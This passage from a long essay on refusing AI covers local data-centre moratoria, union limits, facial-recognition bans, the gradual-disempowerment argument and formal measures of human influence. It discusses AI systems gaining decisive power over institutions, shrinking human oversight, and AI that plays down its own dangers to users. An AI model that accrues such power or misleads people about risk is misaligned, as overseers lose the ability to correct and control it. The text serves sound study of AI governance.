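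The second quarter of 2026 was quieter, with 45 projects worth $68 billion and 843 groups, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). Despite the headline, the figure includes delayed projects, which developers may still build on the same site or elsewhere. In the first report, which counted blocked and delayed projects separately, opponents had blocked only $18 billion of the $64 billion, or 28%.

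These sums are also small compared with the industry's spending. Tom's Hardware puts the largest cloud companies' expected capital spending for 2026 at $745 billion. The figures are not directly comparable, since a project's announced value may cover many years of construction, but the opposition has not stopped the building boom.

The lower figure for spring does not prove that the opposition weakened. A few very large projects can change a quarterly total, and the total leaves out sites where nobody has applied to build. In *Briefing 09/24/2026*, Data Center Watch described governments restricting data centres before any project arrived. Boise, Idaho, did so in November. Greenwood (2026) reports in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* that the mayor spoke of "pulling the emergency brake", although the city had no applications for what she called mega data centers.

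*Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause data centre construction. New York had announced the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centres, the largest kind. Other states hesitated to follow. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium, but the governor vetoed it. The government-relations firm MultiState describes communities turning to ballot measures instead.

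In April, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, approved restrictions on future data centres by roughly two to one in the first referendum of this kind, as Katzenberger (2026) reports in *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum*. The measure requires voters' approval for tax incentives. In June, early results in Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, pointed to an easy win for a permanent ban on data centres, according to Baustin (2026) in *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers*.

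On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local data center measures and favoured limits in 40 of them. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) counts five full bans and twelve partial ones among the measures that passed. Many of the others were modest. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (National Law Review, 2026) describes caps that apply only above 25 megawatts of electrical demand and measures that last only 180 days.

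Councils have mostly chosen pauses too. Memphis rejected an 18-month moratorium on a tied vote and then passed one of 135 days. Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its pause to June 2027. In December, Denton, Texas, adopted a 90-day pause while it revised its rules, as CBS News reports in *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium*. One reason for this caution is that a permanent ban on a lawful use of land would almost certainly fail in court, according to Legal 500's legal analysis *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026). The analysis adds that there is little case law so far, so the new bans are largely untested. Developers have begun to sue over local refusals, with some early victories, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026).

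Aurora, Colorado, shows both what a pause on new data centres can achieve and its limits. The council rejected a six-month moratorium in August and an indefinite one in October. On 23 November it voted unanimously for a pause in much of the city, and that evening the mayor announced that the developer Vantage had abandoned a 500-megawatt project that residents had fought. Days later, residents learned that Microsoft had applied to build another data centre a few hours before the moratorium took effect. One resident complained that the "patchwork approach" of fighting over each city and site separately was failing (OUT FRONT Magazine, *Aurora Hits Pause on New Data Centers After Intense Resident Pushback*, 2026).

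### AI, or water and power?

The official reasons for this opposition are nearly all local rather than objections to AI itself. Memphis's draft law listed electricity, water, backup generators, traffic, noise and air quality. Data Center Watch's first report also found that local concerns, including utility bills and the loss of green space, were the main motive.

CBS News's exit poll from the November elections complicates this. Most voters thought AI would do more harm than good, and those voters opposed a data centre in their community. Voters who expected AI to help society were more open to one. The poll can't show which opinion came first, and people who dislike a noisy data centre nearby may come to dislike AI as a result.

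Official reasons are weak evidence of what residents want, because the law affects which arguments are useful. Legal 500's lawyers explain that a court can overturn a board's decision on a particular permit if the board relied on speculation or personal opinion instead of evidence in the record. A resident who objects to AI itself therefore has good reason to talk about water at the hearing instead. This resembles Pandey and Saxena's legibility trap, except that here the official categories help people refuse.

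Opponents' motives affect what would end the dispute. A developer can answer complaints about water with closed-loop cooling, which a commission in Fort Worth has recommended, and complaints about electricity bills by paying for new power lines. Someone who wants less AI has no reason to accept either. Most of the pauses last only until officials have written rules for new data centres, which suggests that the councils, at least, are setting terms for hosting AI rather than rejecting it.

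Terms set locally can still address a structural problem. Cornell University researchers found that rising energy costs linked to AI data centres in 2025 fell hardest on poorer rural households, according to CBS News. No single developer intends that result, and better models would not prevent it.

### Bargained limits at work

Workers can get their refusal to use AI written into a contract if their employer needs them. The Writers Guild of America, the union of American film and television writers, went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. Under its agreement with the studios that year, AI cannot count as a writer, and studios may not use AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit. Studios also cannot require writers to use AI, and must tell writers when they give them AI-generated material. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees.

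The union won limits on how AI could affect writers' pay and credit across the major studios at once. It did not ban AI from film-making, and it left the question of training unresolved, reserving the right to argue that studios may not train models on writers' work.

Writers could make this bargain because productions stopped when they stopped working. The limits last only as long as the contract, so the union has to defend them at each renewal. It would have less leverage if AI could replace most writers by then.

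### What refusal costs and who can afford it

Whether refusal deprives people of something useful depends largely on what replaces the system. In Idaho, the settlement guaranteed people their original care budgets, so they were better off without the algorithm. Amsterdam dropped Smart Check and went back to caseworkers who had biases of their own.

Sometimes an institution no longer has a human alternative when it needs to withdraw an AI system. The National Eating Disorders Association had fired its hotline staff shortly before users exposed the advice its chatbot, Tessa, was giving, so withdrawing Tessa could not by itself bring back human help. When courts struck down algorithms for allocating care, officials had to scramble to find and train human assessors. Johnson and colleagues recommend that owners budget for a backup from the start. That seems sensible even for people who like the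 technology, because an institution can't refuse a system it can't work without.

This objection is weaker for data centres, since a town that turns one away can still use AI services. The town may lose tax revenue and jobs, though in Aurora the abandoned project would have received up to $39 million in tax rebates.

Another objection is that refusal is a privilege, because a well-known screenwriter can hold out for months while most welfare applicants can't hold out at all. Cases of abandoned algorithms partly support this, since people under government systems generally waited longer than consumers did. When plaintiffs won in Arkansas, the state paid three of them $460,000 in total, but hundreds of others whom the algorithm had harmed in a similar way got nothing.

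But this is mainly an objection to leaving refusal to individuals. The Arkansas lawsuit ended the algorithm's use for everyone subject to it, including people who could never have paid for a lawyer. Tenants at Atlantic Plaza Towers in Brooklyn worked with a legal group to resist their landlord's plan for facial recognition at the entrance. A tenant acting alone would have had to accept it or move out.

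Collective refusal can override people who want the system. Johnson and colleagues cite a survey in which 60% of Indian respondents supported using facial recognition to identify protesters. A majority can favour a system that a minority has strong reason to fear, so a popular vote will not always protect the people most at risk.

### The fate of facial recognition bans

Refusals can also be temporary, and bans on facial recognition are one test of whether they last. Several American cities adopted bans from 2019 onwards, after audits found that commercial systems made more mistakes on women and darker-skinned people. Somerville, Massachusetts, banned city employees from using the technology before they had started. Police unions and conservative advocacy groups lobbied against such bans.

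Some bans were quickly reversed, though not completely. In 2021, Virginia's legislature barred local police from using facial recognition without its specific approval, but the following year it allowed them to use it under conditions. New Orleans banned it in 2020, and in 2022 its council let the police use it to investigate violent crimes. Officials in both places could point to safeguards that had not existed before.

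Police can also work around a ban. *The Washington Post* reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin, where bans remained in force, had repeatedly asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. Cities can prohibit officers from using other agencies' results, but they then have to find out when officers break that rule.

The two reversals show that a council vote is weak protection if a later council can undo it under pressure over crime, though two cases are too few to show how often bans fail. National Law Review says ballot measures, which voters adopt directly, can be more durable than ordinances. A higher level of government can still take the decision away from councils and voters. Pandey and Saxena note that some jurisdictions have already moved to override local review of AI infrastructure.

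Another argument for allowing refusal is that it can be reversed. A town that regrets pausing data centres for six months has lost that time and perhaps one project, but it may have no remedy if it regrets approving one, because state law often protects a project once it has its permits. The new limits may even benefit existing data centres, which will probably face less competition and may charge higher rents, according to National Law Review.

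## The case for protecting humanity's overall influence

The Hollywood writers won limits on AI because the studios needed their work. Governments, companies and cultural institutions also need people, and Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that this need is a large part of why these institutions serve people at all. If AI takes over most human work and judgement, people everywhere could lose the leverage the writers had. Humanity might then permanently lose control of its future, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

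### The argument, premise by premise

The argument starts from the claim that large institutions serve people fairly well today, though this may not last. People control institutions explicitly when they vote or choose what to buy. Institutions also have *implicit alignment*, a tendency to serve people because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. A company that needs skilled staff has to pay them, and a government that needs engineers has a reason to fund schools. Implicit alignment is easy to overlook because no society has ever run without human labour.

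AI could do more and more of that labour, and firms and governments that kept using people would fall behind those that switched to AI. This step assumes that AI keeps improving without interruption, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out about gradual scenarios in general. As the need for people shrinks, the explicit controls weaken too. People without wages have less to spend, so companies have less reason to care what they want. And if people cannot follow laws drafted by AI, they will struggle to judge the politicians who passed them.

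Institutions already reward some conduct that is bad for people, and AI would make it easier to pursue those rewards. A media company that profits from keeping users hooked could use AI to do this more effectively.

The last premise is that the economy, the state and culture affect one another. Rich companies can lobby for laws and pay for media, and the resulting laws and public opinion can make them richer. So if people lose influence in one area, they are likely to lose it in the others, until they can no longer command resources or change decisions. Kulveit and colleagues call this loss of influence an existential catastrophe because it would be permanent.

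*Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* (2025), a later post by a co-author of the paper, argues that these dangers do not come from competition alone. Society already contains patterns that seek influence even when no rival forces them to, and some technologies strengthen one drive in a person at the expense of the rest, as certain drugs do. A world government that ended all competition would not automatically remove these dangers.

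The opening premise can also be doubted. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the framework assumes institutions serve people well enough now for feedback to correct them. Detroit's residents and Amsterdam's welfare recipients might disagree with that assumption. This does not refute the forecast, since people with little influence can still lose it, but a remedy that only preserved today's level of influence would offer them very little.

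### Taxes, soldiers and oil

The state is the clearest example, because a government needs its citizens' money. In a hypothetical country, national income is 100 units, 60 of which are wages, and the government taxes all income at 30%. Wages therefore supply 18 of its 30 units of revenue. Then AI doubles national income to 200 while wages fall to 10. Revenue doubles to 60, but only 3 units come from wages. The government can afford better schools and hospitals, but it has much less to lose by neglecting workers, who now supply 5% of its revenue instead of 60%.

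Governments also need people to enforce their orders. A ruler who wants to crush a protest has to find thousands of police officers and soldiers willing to do it, and some of them may have relatives in the crowd. If they refuse, the ruler may fall. Automated surveillance and weapons would remove this check, and elections would protect people less if a government could safely ignore the result.

Officials may come to rely on AI in ordinary government too. They could ask it which laws to pass, then have it write them and explain what they mean. Politicians would keep their formal authority but do less and less of the governing.

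Kulveit and colleagues compare this future to *rentier states*, which live on income from a resource such as oil. A government funded by oil has less need of a productive, educated population and less reason to answer to taxpayers.

*Concrete Research Projects* includes Norway, which has a great deal of oil and a healthy democracy, among the historical cases worth studying. Norway was already a democracy when it found the oil, which suggests that good institutions can survive a change in where the state's money comes from. But Norway still needs its citizens to work as nurses, soldiers and civil servants. Even an oil monarchy needs human police, though it can hire some of them abroad. A state with highly capable AI might need almost nobody, and we have no example of a democracy in that position, so the oil comparison probably understates the problem in one respect.

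### Shifted burdens

If most people lose their wages, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would shift a burden from the economy to the state. People who had lost their bargaining power as workers would then rely on the government for income at a time when it no longer needed them.

Suppose the invented country's government pays out 20 of its 60 units of revenue. People who own no capital then live on 7 units of wages after tax and 20 from the state. A worker who dislikes one employer can look for another, but most people cannot easily change governments. If officials cut the payments, the recipients cannot threaten to stop working, because hardly anyone needs their work.

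This is a weak argument against redistribution, without which these people would have only the 7 units. But it shows that redistribution cannot be the whole remedy, because something has to keep the state paying. The same problem arises if people hope culture will restrain the state, or the state will restrain culture. A free press can expose a bad government, but not if the companies that benefit from that government also produce most of the news.

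### Four kinds of intervention

Kulveit and colleagues propose to measure how much influence people and AI systems have, limit AI's influence, strengthen human influence, and align the whole system with human interests.

Measurement would use indicators such as AI's share of economic activity, so that governments could see human influence declining before it was lost. Limits on AI might require a human to oversee critical decisions, stop AI systems from owning assets, or tax the income they generate. Kulveit and colleagues regard these limits mostly as stopgaps because keeping them means giving up more as AI improves. If an AI system is only slightly better than an official, little is lost by requiring the official to sign every decision. Once the system can do a week of the official's work in a minute, a country that keeps the rule loses most of that speed, and rivals gain an advantage by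 dropping it. *Concrete Research Projects* describes such red tape as "basically doomed in the long term, and pretty crucial in the short term". The restrictions on data centres face similar pressure, though they can still give people time to develop something better.

Kulveit and colleagues want to strengthen human influence through faster and more representative democratic processes, AI output that people can understand, better forecasting, and AI delegates that can keep up with other AI systems.

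*Concrete Research Projects* gives the fullest explanation of why more direct democracy may not be enough. A vote turns what people want into decisions, but institutions also shape what people want. Voters can act against their own long-term interests or support a destructive change in values. Healthy democracies have constitutions and courts, and citizens who want to keep them. If AI-driven media weakened that desire, frequent referendums would speed up democracy's decline.

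The mothers in Arnstein's essay who asked only for playgrounds are a modest example, and she proposed letting residents help draw up the options. The remedy for protecting humanity's overall influence is to work out how a society and its members can keep each other on course, which Kulveit and colleagues call aligning the whole system. The post describes the goal as a "friendly Leviathan", a state that is neither too strong nor absent, and acknowledges that the idea may sound like totalitarian brainwashing. It also raises the question of who would decide that a change in values was destructive.

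Nobody yet knows how to do this. The post's best guess is that people will have to wait for early, well-aligned AI systems to solve the problem, although it recommends trying to solve it before then. It also says people should at least consider that the best future may be one in which nobody builds AI that matches humans in all areas. The two families of remedy overlap here, because somebody would have to refuse to build it.

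### Keeping people useful

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine extend the oil comparison, calling the danger the "intelligence curse" after the "resource curse" of countries whose natural wealth leaves their people poor. They argue that institutional reform alone would be unstable, because the curse erodes the incentive to keep the reforms. They therefore propose both stronger democratic institutions and technology that keeps people economically relevant for as long as possible.

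Drago and Laine's programme begins with preventing catastrophes, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and monitoring wastewater for new diseases. These measures also have a political purpose, because Drago and Laine expect that a disaster caused by AI would lead governments to centralise control of the technology, and that whoever held it would then have little reason to care about anyone else. For the same reason, they oppose proposals for a global body with power to decide who may train large models, although making refusal work worldwide might require one.

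Drago and Laine then want developers to spread AI widely, in forms that make workers more productive instead of replacing them. Examples include better interfaces, models that a small business can adapt with its own knowledge, and cheaper computing power. Later, when people can no longer compete with AI, each person might own AI systems that earn money for them. Drago and Laine would ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards, so that humans remain the ultimate owners.

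For democracy, they recommend campaign finance reform, stronger anti-corruption laws, and faster courts and legislatures, since an executive using AI could otherwise act faster than both. They also suggest a public wealth fund that must pay citizens a fixed share, or a constitutional duty to meet basic needs. Either would be harder to cut than an ordinary benefit, though a government that did not need its citizens might eventually change the constitution too.

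Drago and Laine admit that making workers more productive will not protect them forever. In 2025, they used trends published by the evaluation organisation METR to estimate that AI was almost seven years away from completing month-long software tasks 80% of the time. But in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK AI Security Institute (May 2026) estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete on METR's 80% measure was doubling every 4.2 months, which would make the wait much shorter.

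### Greenblatt's doubts about priorities

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks much of this effort would go to the wrong places. In *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, Greenblatt (2025) doubts that all humans would lose power, but finds it quite plausible that a small group would take most of it. His ranking of remedies is a quick guess, since he spent about an hour and a half on the post, but he gives reasons for it.

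Greenblatt sees little value in helping make workers more productive with AI, because companies already have huge incentives to do that. The same work may also speed up AI development and so bring full automation closer. He thinks freely available models would struggle to compete with those of the biggest companies, and that forcing companies to release their most capable models would help people who want to make bioweapons. Work on redistribution and democracy seems good to him, but not the best use of effort now. He would leave most research on aligning civilisation to future AI advisers, and *Concrete Research Projects* gives a similar best guess.

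His own priorities include AI delegates and a rule that companies must let outsiders customise their models. He also wants to make the public more aware of what AI can do, through transparency, demonstrations and frequent releases of new models, so that people bargain while they still have power.

One of the originators of the intelligence curse idea replied beneath Greenblatt's post. He agreed that extra productivity matters less if AI advances very quickly, but said that people who achieve a lot in the last years of human labour will enter the next period in a stronger position. He also thought the race to build autonomous AI owed much to the beliefs and culture of the leading companies, so other designs could still win. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that a human working with AI is nearly always worth less than an AI that can replace the human.

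Most of the dispute depends on this last point. If replacement is far more profitable, firms will abandon tools that assist workers as soon as they can, and the Drago and Laine programme will have gained people little time. But people could use that time to acquire property and write laws if human judgement stays valuable for years.

### Property rights

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, objects that people may not need jobs to keep their influence. When wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. AI could invest their money for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, their owners could make more copies until competition drove wages down to the cost of running the systems. If wages stayed high, governments could tax them at over 50% and give the money to people.

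The economic argument has a gap. Kulveit and colleagues explain why people would stop earning, but falling wages do not by themselves transfer property from humans to machines. Many retirees live comfortably without working, and few people would say they have lost control of the economy to their pension funds.

Retirees, however, live under governments that depend on workers, and most workers hope to retire one day. Property also depends on courts and police to protect it, so title deeds may not protect owners whom the state no longer needs. *Concrete Research Projects* predicts that property rights will not hold by default, and criticizes many existing models for assuming that they will. It suggests, as an open research question, studying the decline of the aristocracy in Britain and elsewhere, where a propertied class lost its position without much bloodshed.

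Even if property rights hold, most people own little. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that economic power would become highly concentrated among humans. Property rights would therefore protect humanity's total influence far better than the average person's. A related objection is that the economy may grow faster than the human share of it shrinks. If people kept 1% of an economy that had grown a thousandfold, they would be ten times richer than before. But they would still be outbid for anything scarce, including land and political favour.

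### Aligned AI

AI that faithfully follows people's wishes might also solve the problem. According to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, only a few dozen people would control the leading countries and AI companies. They would want to know if they were about to lose power, and they could ask truthful AI assistants. Because the group is so small and its members deal with one another repeatedly, they could probably agree to stop. The notes offer a guess that the disempowerment of all humans despite successful alignment is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

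Defenders of the argument sometimes answer with a simple model. Two teams, each made up of people and AI systems, compete for power. One team tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The other gives the same instruction but adds the condition that its people must stay in charge. The team without this condition wins, but its people may no longer be in charge.

The model assumes that only one team can survive and that staying in charge puts a team at a disadvantage. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes the second assumption, because people can delegate work to AI and still keep the proceeds. For example, an investor can tell an AI system to make as much money as possible, never check its work, and still own the profits.

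Kulveit (2025) argues in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* that if every person gets an AI representative, companies and states will have them too, and probably better ones. Someone who sues a large company today faces other human minds and may outwit them, but a cheap model would have much less chance against the best one the company can buy. Kulveit concludes that such representatives would help, but that people also need a state that is aligned with empowering them. His argument implies that this kind of state will decay, so people would have to secure it early.

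Some people may not want the truth either. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes a scenario with about 20 leading AI companies, in which users who profit from flawed AI adopt beliefs that justify it. These users prefer AI that plays down the danger, and they treat warnings as attacks on their status. More careful people keep some control, but their share shrinks. The notes describe this scenario as more convincing than expected, although it requires somewhat misaligned AI.

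Their author also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad, because humans are often selfish and incompetent and well-aligned AI might govern better. This is an argument about results, but anyone who accepts Maas and Moreno Inglés's account of domination will reply that people living under a wise AI they cannot remove are still at its mercy.

### Time to respond

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a gradual problem gives people time to react, whereas resistance to a coup or an AI takeover may come too late. On this view, most of the work can wait because people will understand gradual disempowerment better once it begins, will have more capable AI to help them, and will have enormous incentives to act if everyone is losing.

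Subramanyam Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* that people would lose the ability to respond. Institutions that see human judgement as slow and expensive will remove it. People then lose the skills they no longer use, and eventually cannot contest AI's decisions. Sahoo describes this mechanism without measuring it, but a small example is the National Eating Disorders Association, which had no hotline staff left to replace its chatbot.

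The campaigns against data centres show that people can organise quickly. But they were responding to local nuisances they could see, and their councils still had the power to say no. A slow loss of influence may be much harder to notice, and the people who notice it will need some power left to act.

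## How human influence would be measured and added up

People could notice a slow loss of influence only if they measured something that changed as the loss happened. The simplest candidates are ordinary statistics, such as the labour share, which is the share of national income that goes to wages. In the invented country where AI pushed wages down, it drops from 60% to 5%. Other candidates are the share of decisions that AI makes, the share of articles, music and software it produces, and the complexity of laws, since people struggle to contest a law they cannot follow. The public website *Tracking AI Influence* gathers indicators of AI's influence on the economy, culture and society.

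In his interview with RAND, Boudreaux adds that an organisation could track how often its staff override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and whether a system handles one task or many. He cares more about how these change over the years than about any single measurement.

### Why AI use is not enough

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a short forum post, objects that many proposed indicators do not distinguish uses of AI that give people power from uses that take it away. If everybody has AI write all their code, they may have lost control of their software, or they may be able to build things they never could before. Similarly, the labour share falls both when machines replace workers who have no other income and when workers retire early on dividends from shares they own.

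The rate at which people override AI has the same problem. Suppose an official overrides 20 of 1,000 recommendations. That is the right number if only those 20 were bad, but if 200 were bad, she approved at least 180 bad ones and is probably barely looking at them. The post suggests testing for this by sending human overseers examples they should flag. An auditor might slip 50 bad recommendations into the official's pile. If she catches 45, her review is a meaningful check on the AI, but if she catches five, it adds very little.

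A commenter on the post thought such tests would catch many failures, but mostly ones the testers expected. The tests would also leave out institutional reasons for poor oversight. An official may spot an error and say nothing because her employer fears being sued, or she may report it and wait months for a response.

The post also suggests interviewing people who use AI in a given job, asking whether they feel disempowered, and checking whether they can predict what a system will do. An artist who can realise a particular vision has power over the result, while someone who prompts an image generator and chooses among its pictures is closer to a curator. These methods are slower and more expensive than counting AI users, and their results are harder to add up across a country. Formal models are meant to solve this last problem.

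### RAND's decisive coalitions

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) starts from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A decisive coalition is a set of participants whose agreement is enough to settle a collective decision. It is minimal if removing any one member would make it no longer decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and how many humans and AI systems they contain.

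A council that decides by simple majority shows how this works. It has five human members, and it gradually gives seats to AI systems.

| AI seats | Votes needed | Minimal decisive coalitions | With humans only | With AIs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 35 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 126 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | 210 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 462 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose humans hold five seats and decisions require a majority. The humans can decide alone if there are four AI seats, neither side can if there are five, and the AIs can if there are six. The human share of seats falls gradually from 56% to 50% to 45%, so that figure alone doesn't show the change in who can decide.

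The humans lose a good deal of influence before the AIs get a fifth seat. When the council had only human members, any three could outvote the other two. With four AI seats, the humans can decide alone only if all five agree. If the AIs vote together, they can settle every question on which the humans disagree. For example, when the humans split three to two, the AIs can give the smaller side a majority of six to three.

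Moon and Boudreaux call this route *AI enfranchisement*, because AI systems gain decision-making power. In *human disenfranchisement*, people drop out of the process. If the council abolished three human seats and gave none to AI, the human share of votes would stay at 100%, but two people would now decide everything. The size of the minimal coalition would reflect this change by falling from three to two.

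*Agenda control* is the hardest route to detect. Suppose the council's staff have an AI system reduce 40 proposals to a shortlist of three, and five human councillors then vote. Counting seats or votes would show complete human control, yet the councillors never learn what the other 37 proposals were. An auditor would have to examine the rejected proposals, perhaps by asking people to draw up their own shortlist and comparing the two. Institutions can also narrow an agenda without AI, as they do in the legibility trap.

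In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Boudreaux says people might not recover from this because the AI systems in charge would have to choose to hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be expensive and complicated. But the coalition need not consist of AI systems. A human dictator with obedient machines would also meet the mathematical condition, so anyone monitoring the approach to this state also has to look at who belongs to the coalition.

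### Human participation thresholds

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum requirements for human presence in decisive coalitions in high-stakes areas such as democratic government, military applications and critical infrastructure. They do not propose numbers. They say the right threshold depends on what each field needs for legitimacy and for reversing a decision.

The form of the rule matters as much as the number. A council with five AI seats satisfies the rule that every decisive coalition must include at least one human, and a council with six breaks it. But this rule guarantees only that the humans can block a decision if they all oppose it. A rule that three of the five humans must agree would give any three of them a veto, however many AI seats there were. The humans still could not pass anything by themselves once the council had five AI members.

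Neither rule would help much if the humans approved whatever the AIs proposed. Moon and Boudreaux therefore also want organisations to check whether they could restore human decision-making if needed, which means keeping people with the necessary knowledge. The state officials who had to rush to find human assessors after courts struck down their care algorithms would have failed this check.

Moon and Boudreaux consider their metrics applicable to a wide variety of decisions, but the metrics are easiest to apply where somebody can list the participants and the voting rule. No one votes on how many suitable applicants a city's employers will reject, for example, so an analyst would first have to decide whose agreement settled the matter. Counting AI seats would also show a loss of human influence when an AI delegate votes exactly as its owner would have, although the owner has arguably lost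 nothing. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making, which existing tests for cyberattacks and biological risks do not cover.

### Counting the goals a person can attain

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) wanted an objective that would make AI systems protect and increase people's power without having to guess what each person wants. So they measure an individual's power by how many different goals she could attain if she had them.

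A goal here is any condition that a person might want the world to satisfy. For each possible goal, the AI system estimates how likely the person would be to attain it if she tried, with a discount for delay. Heitzig and Potham call the result her capability, C. The estimate allows for her mistakes and for how other people are likely to behave. Her individual power, I, combines the capabilities for all her possible goals:

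I = log2(sum over goals of C^ζ)

The logarithm expresses power in bits, so each extra bit means twice as many attainable goals. Someone who can choose freely among eight goals, and is sure to attain whichever she picks, has 3 bits of power. With 16 goals, she has 4.

The parameter ζ (zeta) gives more weight to goals a person can attain reliably. It must be greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham think 2 is a natural choice. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* illustrates why reliability matters with an AI that hands a person a remote control for the universe without telling her what the buttons do. Suppose the control has eight buttons with eight different outcomes. If the buttons are labeled, she has 3 bits of power over the outcome. Without labels, she has a one-in-eight chance of getting whichever outcome she wants. With ζ at 2, each outcome then contributes (1/8)², or 1/64,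 and the eight terms add up to 1/8, which gives her −3 bits.

An older measure, which researchers also call "empowerment", is how much information a person's actions can carry about what happens next. Heitzig and Potham point out that an AI maximising it would offer people as many options as possible. Their own measure accounts for people making more mistakes when they have more options. In a simple model of a person who usually but not always picks the option she wants, the best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β describes how reliably she chooses. If β and ζ are both 2, an AI should offer her about six options.

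### From one person to everybody

To combine individuals into an aggregate, P, Heitzig and Potham use this formula:

P = −log2(sum over people of 2^(−ξI))

Each person adds a term that shrinks as her power grows, so people with little power dominate the sum. The parameter ξ (xi) controls how strongly they dominate it.

When ξ = 1, two people with 3 bits each contribute 1/8 apiece, so the sum is 1/4 and P is 2. If one rises to 10 bits while the other falls to 1, their terms become 1/1,024 and 1/2, and P drops to about 1.0, even though the plain sum of their bits rises from 6 to 11. P cannot exceed 1 while the second person has only 1 bit, however powerful the first becomes.

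Heitzig and Potham have a good answer to the complaint that a measure of aggregate human influence could stay high while a ruler with obedient machines held nearly all of it. They wrote down conditions, or axioms, that an aggregate ought to satisfy and proved which formulas satisfy them, rather than simply picking a formula that favours equality. One axiom, inequality aversion, requires the aggregate, P, to rise whenever power moves from a stronger person to a weaker one, as long as the weaker person doesn't overtake the stronger.

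Some of the other axioms would trouble sociotechnical critics. *Anonymity* requires P to depend only on how many people have each level of power, not on who they are. This stops an AI from favouring anyone. But if half a city's residents have 1 bit and half have 5, P is the same whether the weaker half is a random mixture or consists entirely of one ethnic group. Pooling the pymetrics records hid shortfalls for Black applicants in a similar way. To see such a pattern, an analyst would have to calculate P separately for each group.

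*Individualism* requires P to depend only on the power of individuals. A union can stop production, while a worker who walks out alone usually can't. The calculation of one worker's power assumes that her colleagues might want any number of things, so a strike that they would all have to join adds little to it. Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote that one could also measure the collective power of every group. For just 30 people, that would mean measuring over a billion groups.

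An advantage of treating other people this way is that it partly accounts for the domination that Maas and Moreno Inglés object to. If a dictator could come to want many different things, some of them bad for his subjects, their capabilities are lower even while he treats them kindly. But the total does not show who dominates whom.

Population size also affects P. Each additional person with finite power adds a positive term to the sum, which lowers P. Two people with 3 bits each give P = 2, but three such people give only about 1.4, although nobody is worse off. Dividing the sum by the number of people would remove this effect, but it would violate another axiom, under which adding someone with unlimited power must leave P unchanged. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that very large applications will probably raise problems of population ethics and of who counts as human. Until someone solves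 these problems, it would be unwise to use P to compare countries, or to compare one country with itself over a century.

### How strongly to protect the weakest

The formula does not fix the value of ξ. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), an earlier version of the work, recommended at least 1, to protect a person's "last" bit of power. The 2026 paper permits any value above 0, including 0.5, which protects people much less than 1 does. At 0.5, P still rises if one person loses her only choice while another goes from two options to ten.

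Heitzig and Potham prove that if everyone starts with 1 bit, no gain to k other people can make up for one person's loss of her last bit when k is at most 2^ξ − 1, but a large enough gain can when k is higher. With ξ = 1, the limit is one other person, so gains to two others can be enough. For example, if three people have two options each, and one loses her choice entirely while the other two go up to five, P rises.

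They expect some readers to find this level of inequality aversion extreme, and defend it with the idea of minimal individual rights. But for a large population, ξ = 1 looks too weak. It would have to be about 10 to protect one person's last choice against gains to everybody else in a town of 1,000, and about 33 for the whole world. At such values, P depends almost entirely on the weakest people. A society that used the measure would have to choose a value between these extremes, and the axioms do not determine which.

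P also counts only human power, in absolute terms. If AI doubled everyone's options while its own power grew a thousandfold, P would rise. Heitzig and Potham accept that an AI might gain more power than the people it helps, for instance by making discoveries that only it can understand, and say it is debatable whether this would be a problem. Kulveit and colleagues would presumably see it as one, because they worry about who steers society as well as what individuals can get from it.

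### Power between groups

In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2025) propose an index that would track power among four groups they do not treat as interchangeable: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. They see power as a relation between two parties, in which what one wants affects what the other does, so they see little sense in giving a technology company a single number for its "total power" over everyone.

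Each relation between two groups would be described by several dimensions. These include the resources one party has, how it uses them, which of the other party's actions it can affect and how much, and what each side gives up to exert the influence or comply with it. For example, a government can pass a law that forces a company to act, and a company can fund a university's research. Four groups have twelve such relations, because government's power over companies is separate from companies' power over government. Describing each relation by six dimensions would take 72 entries.

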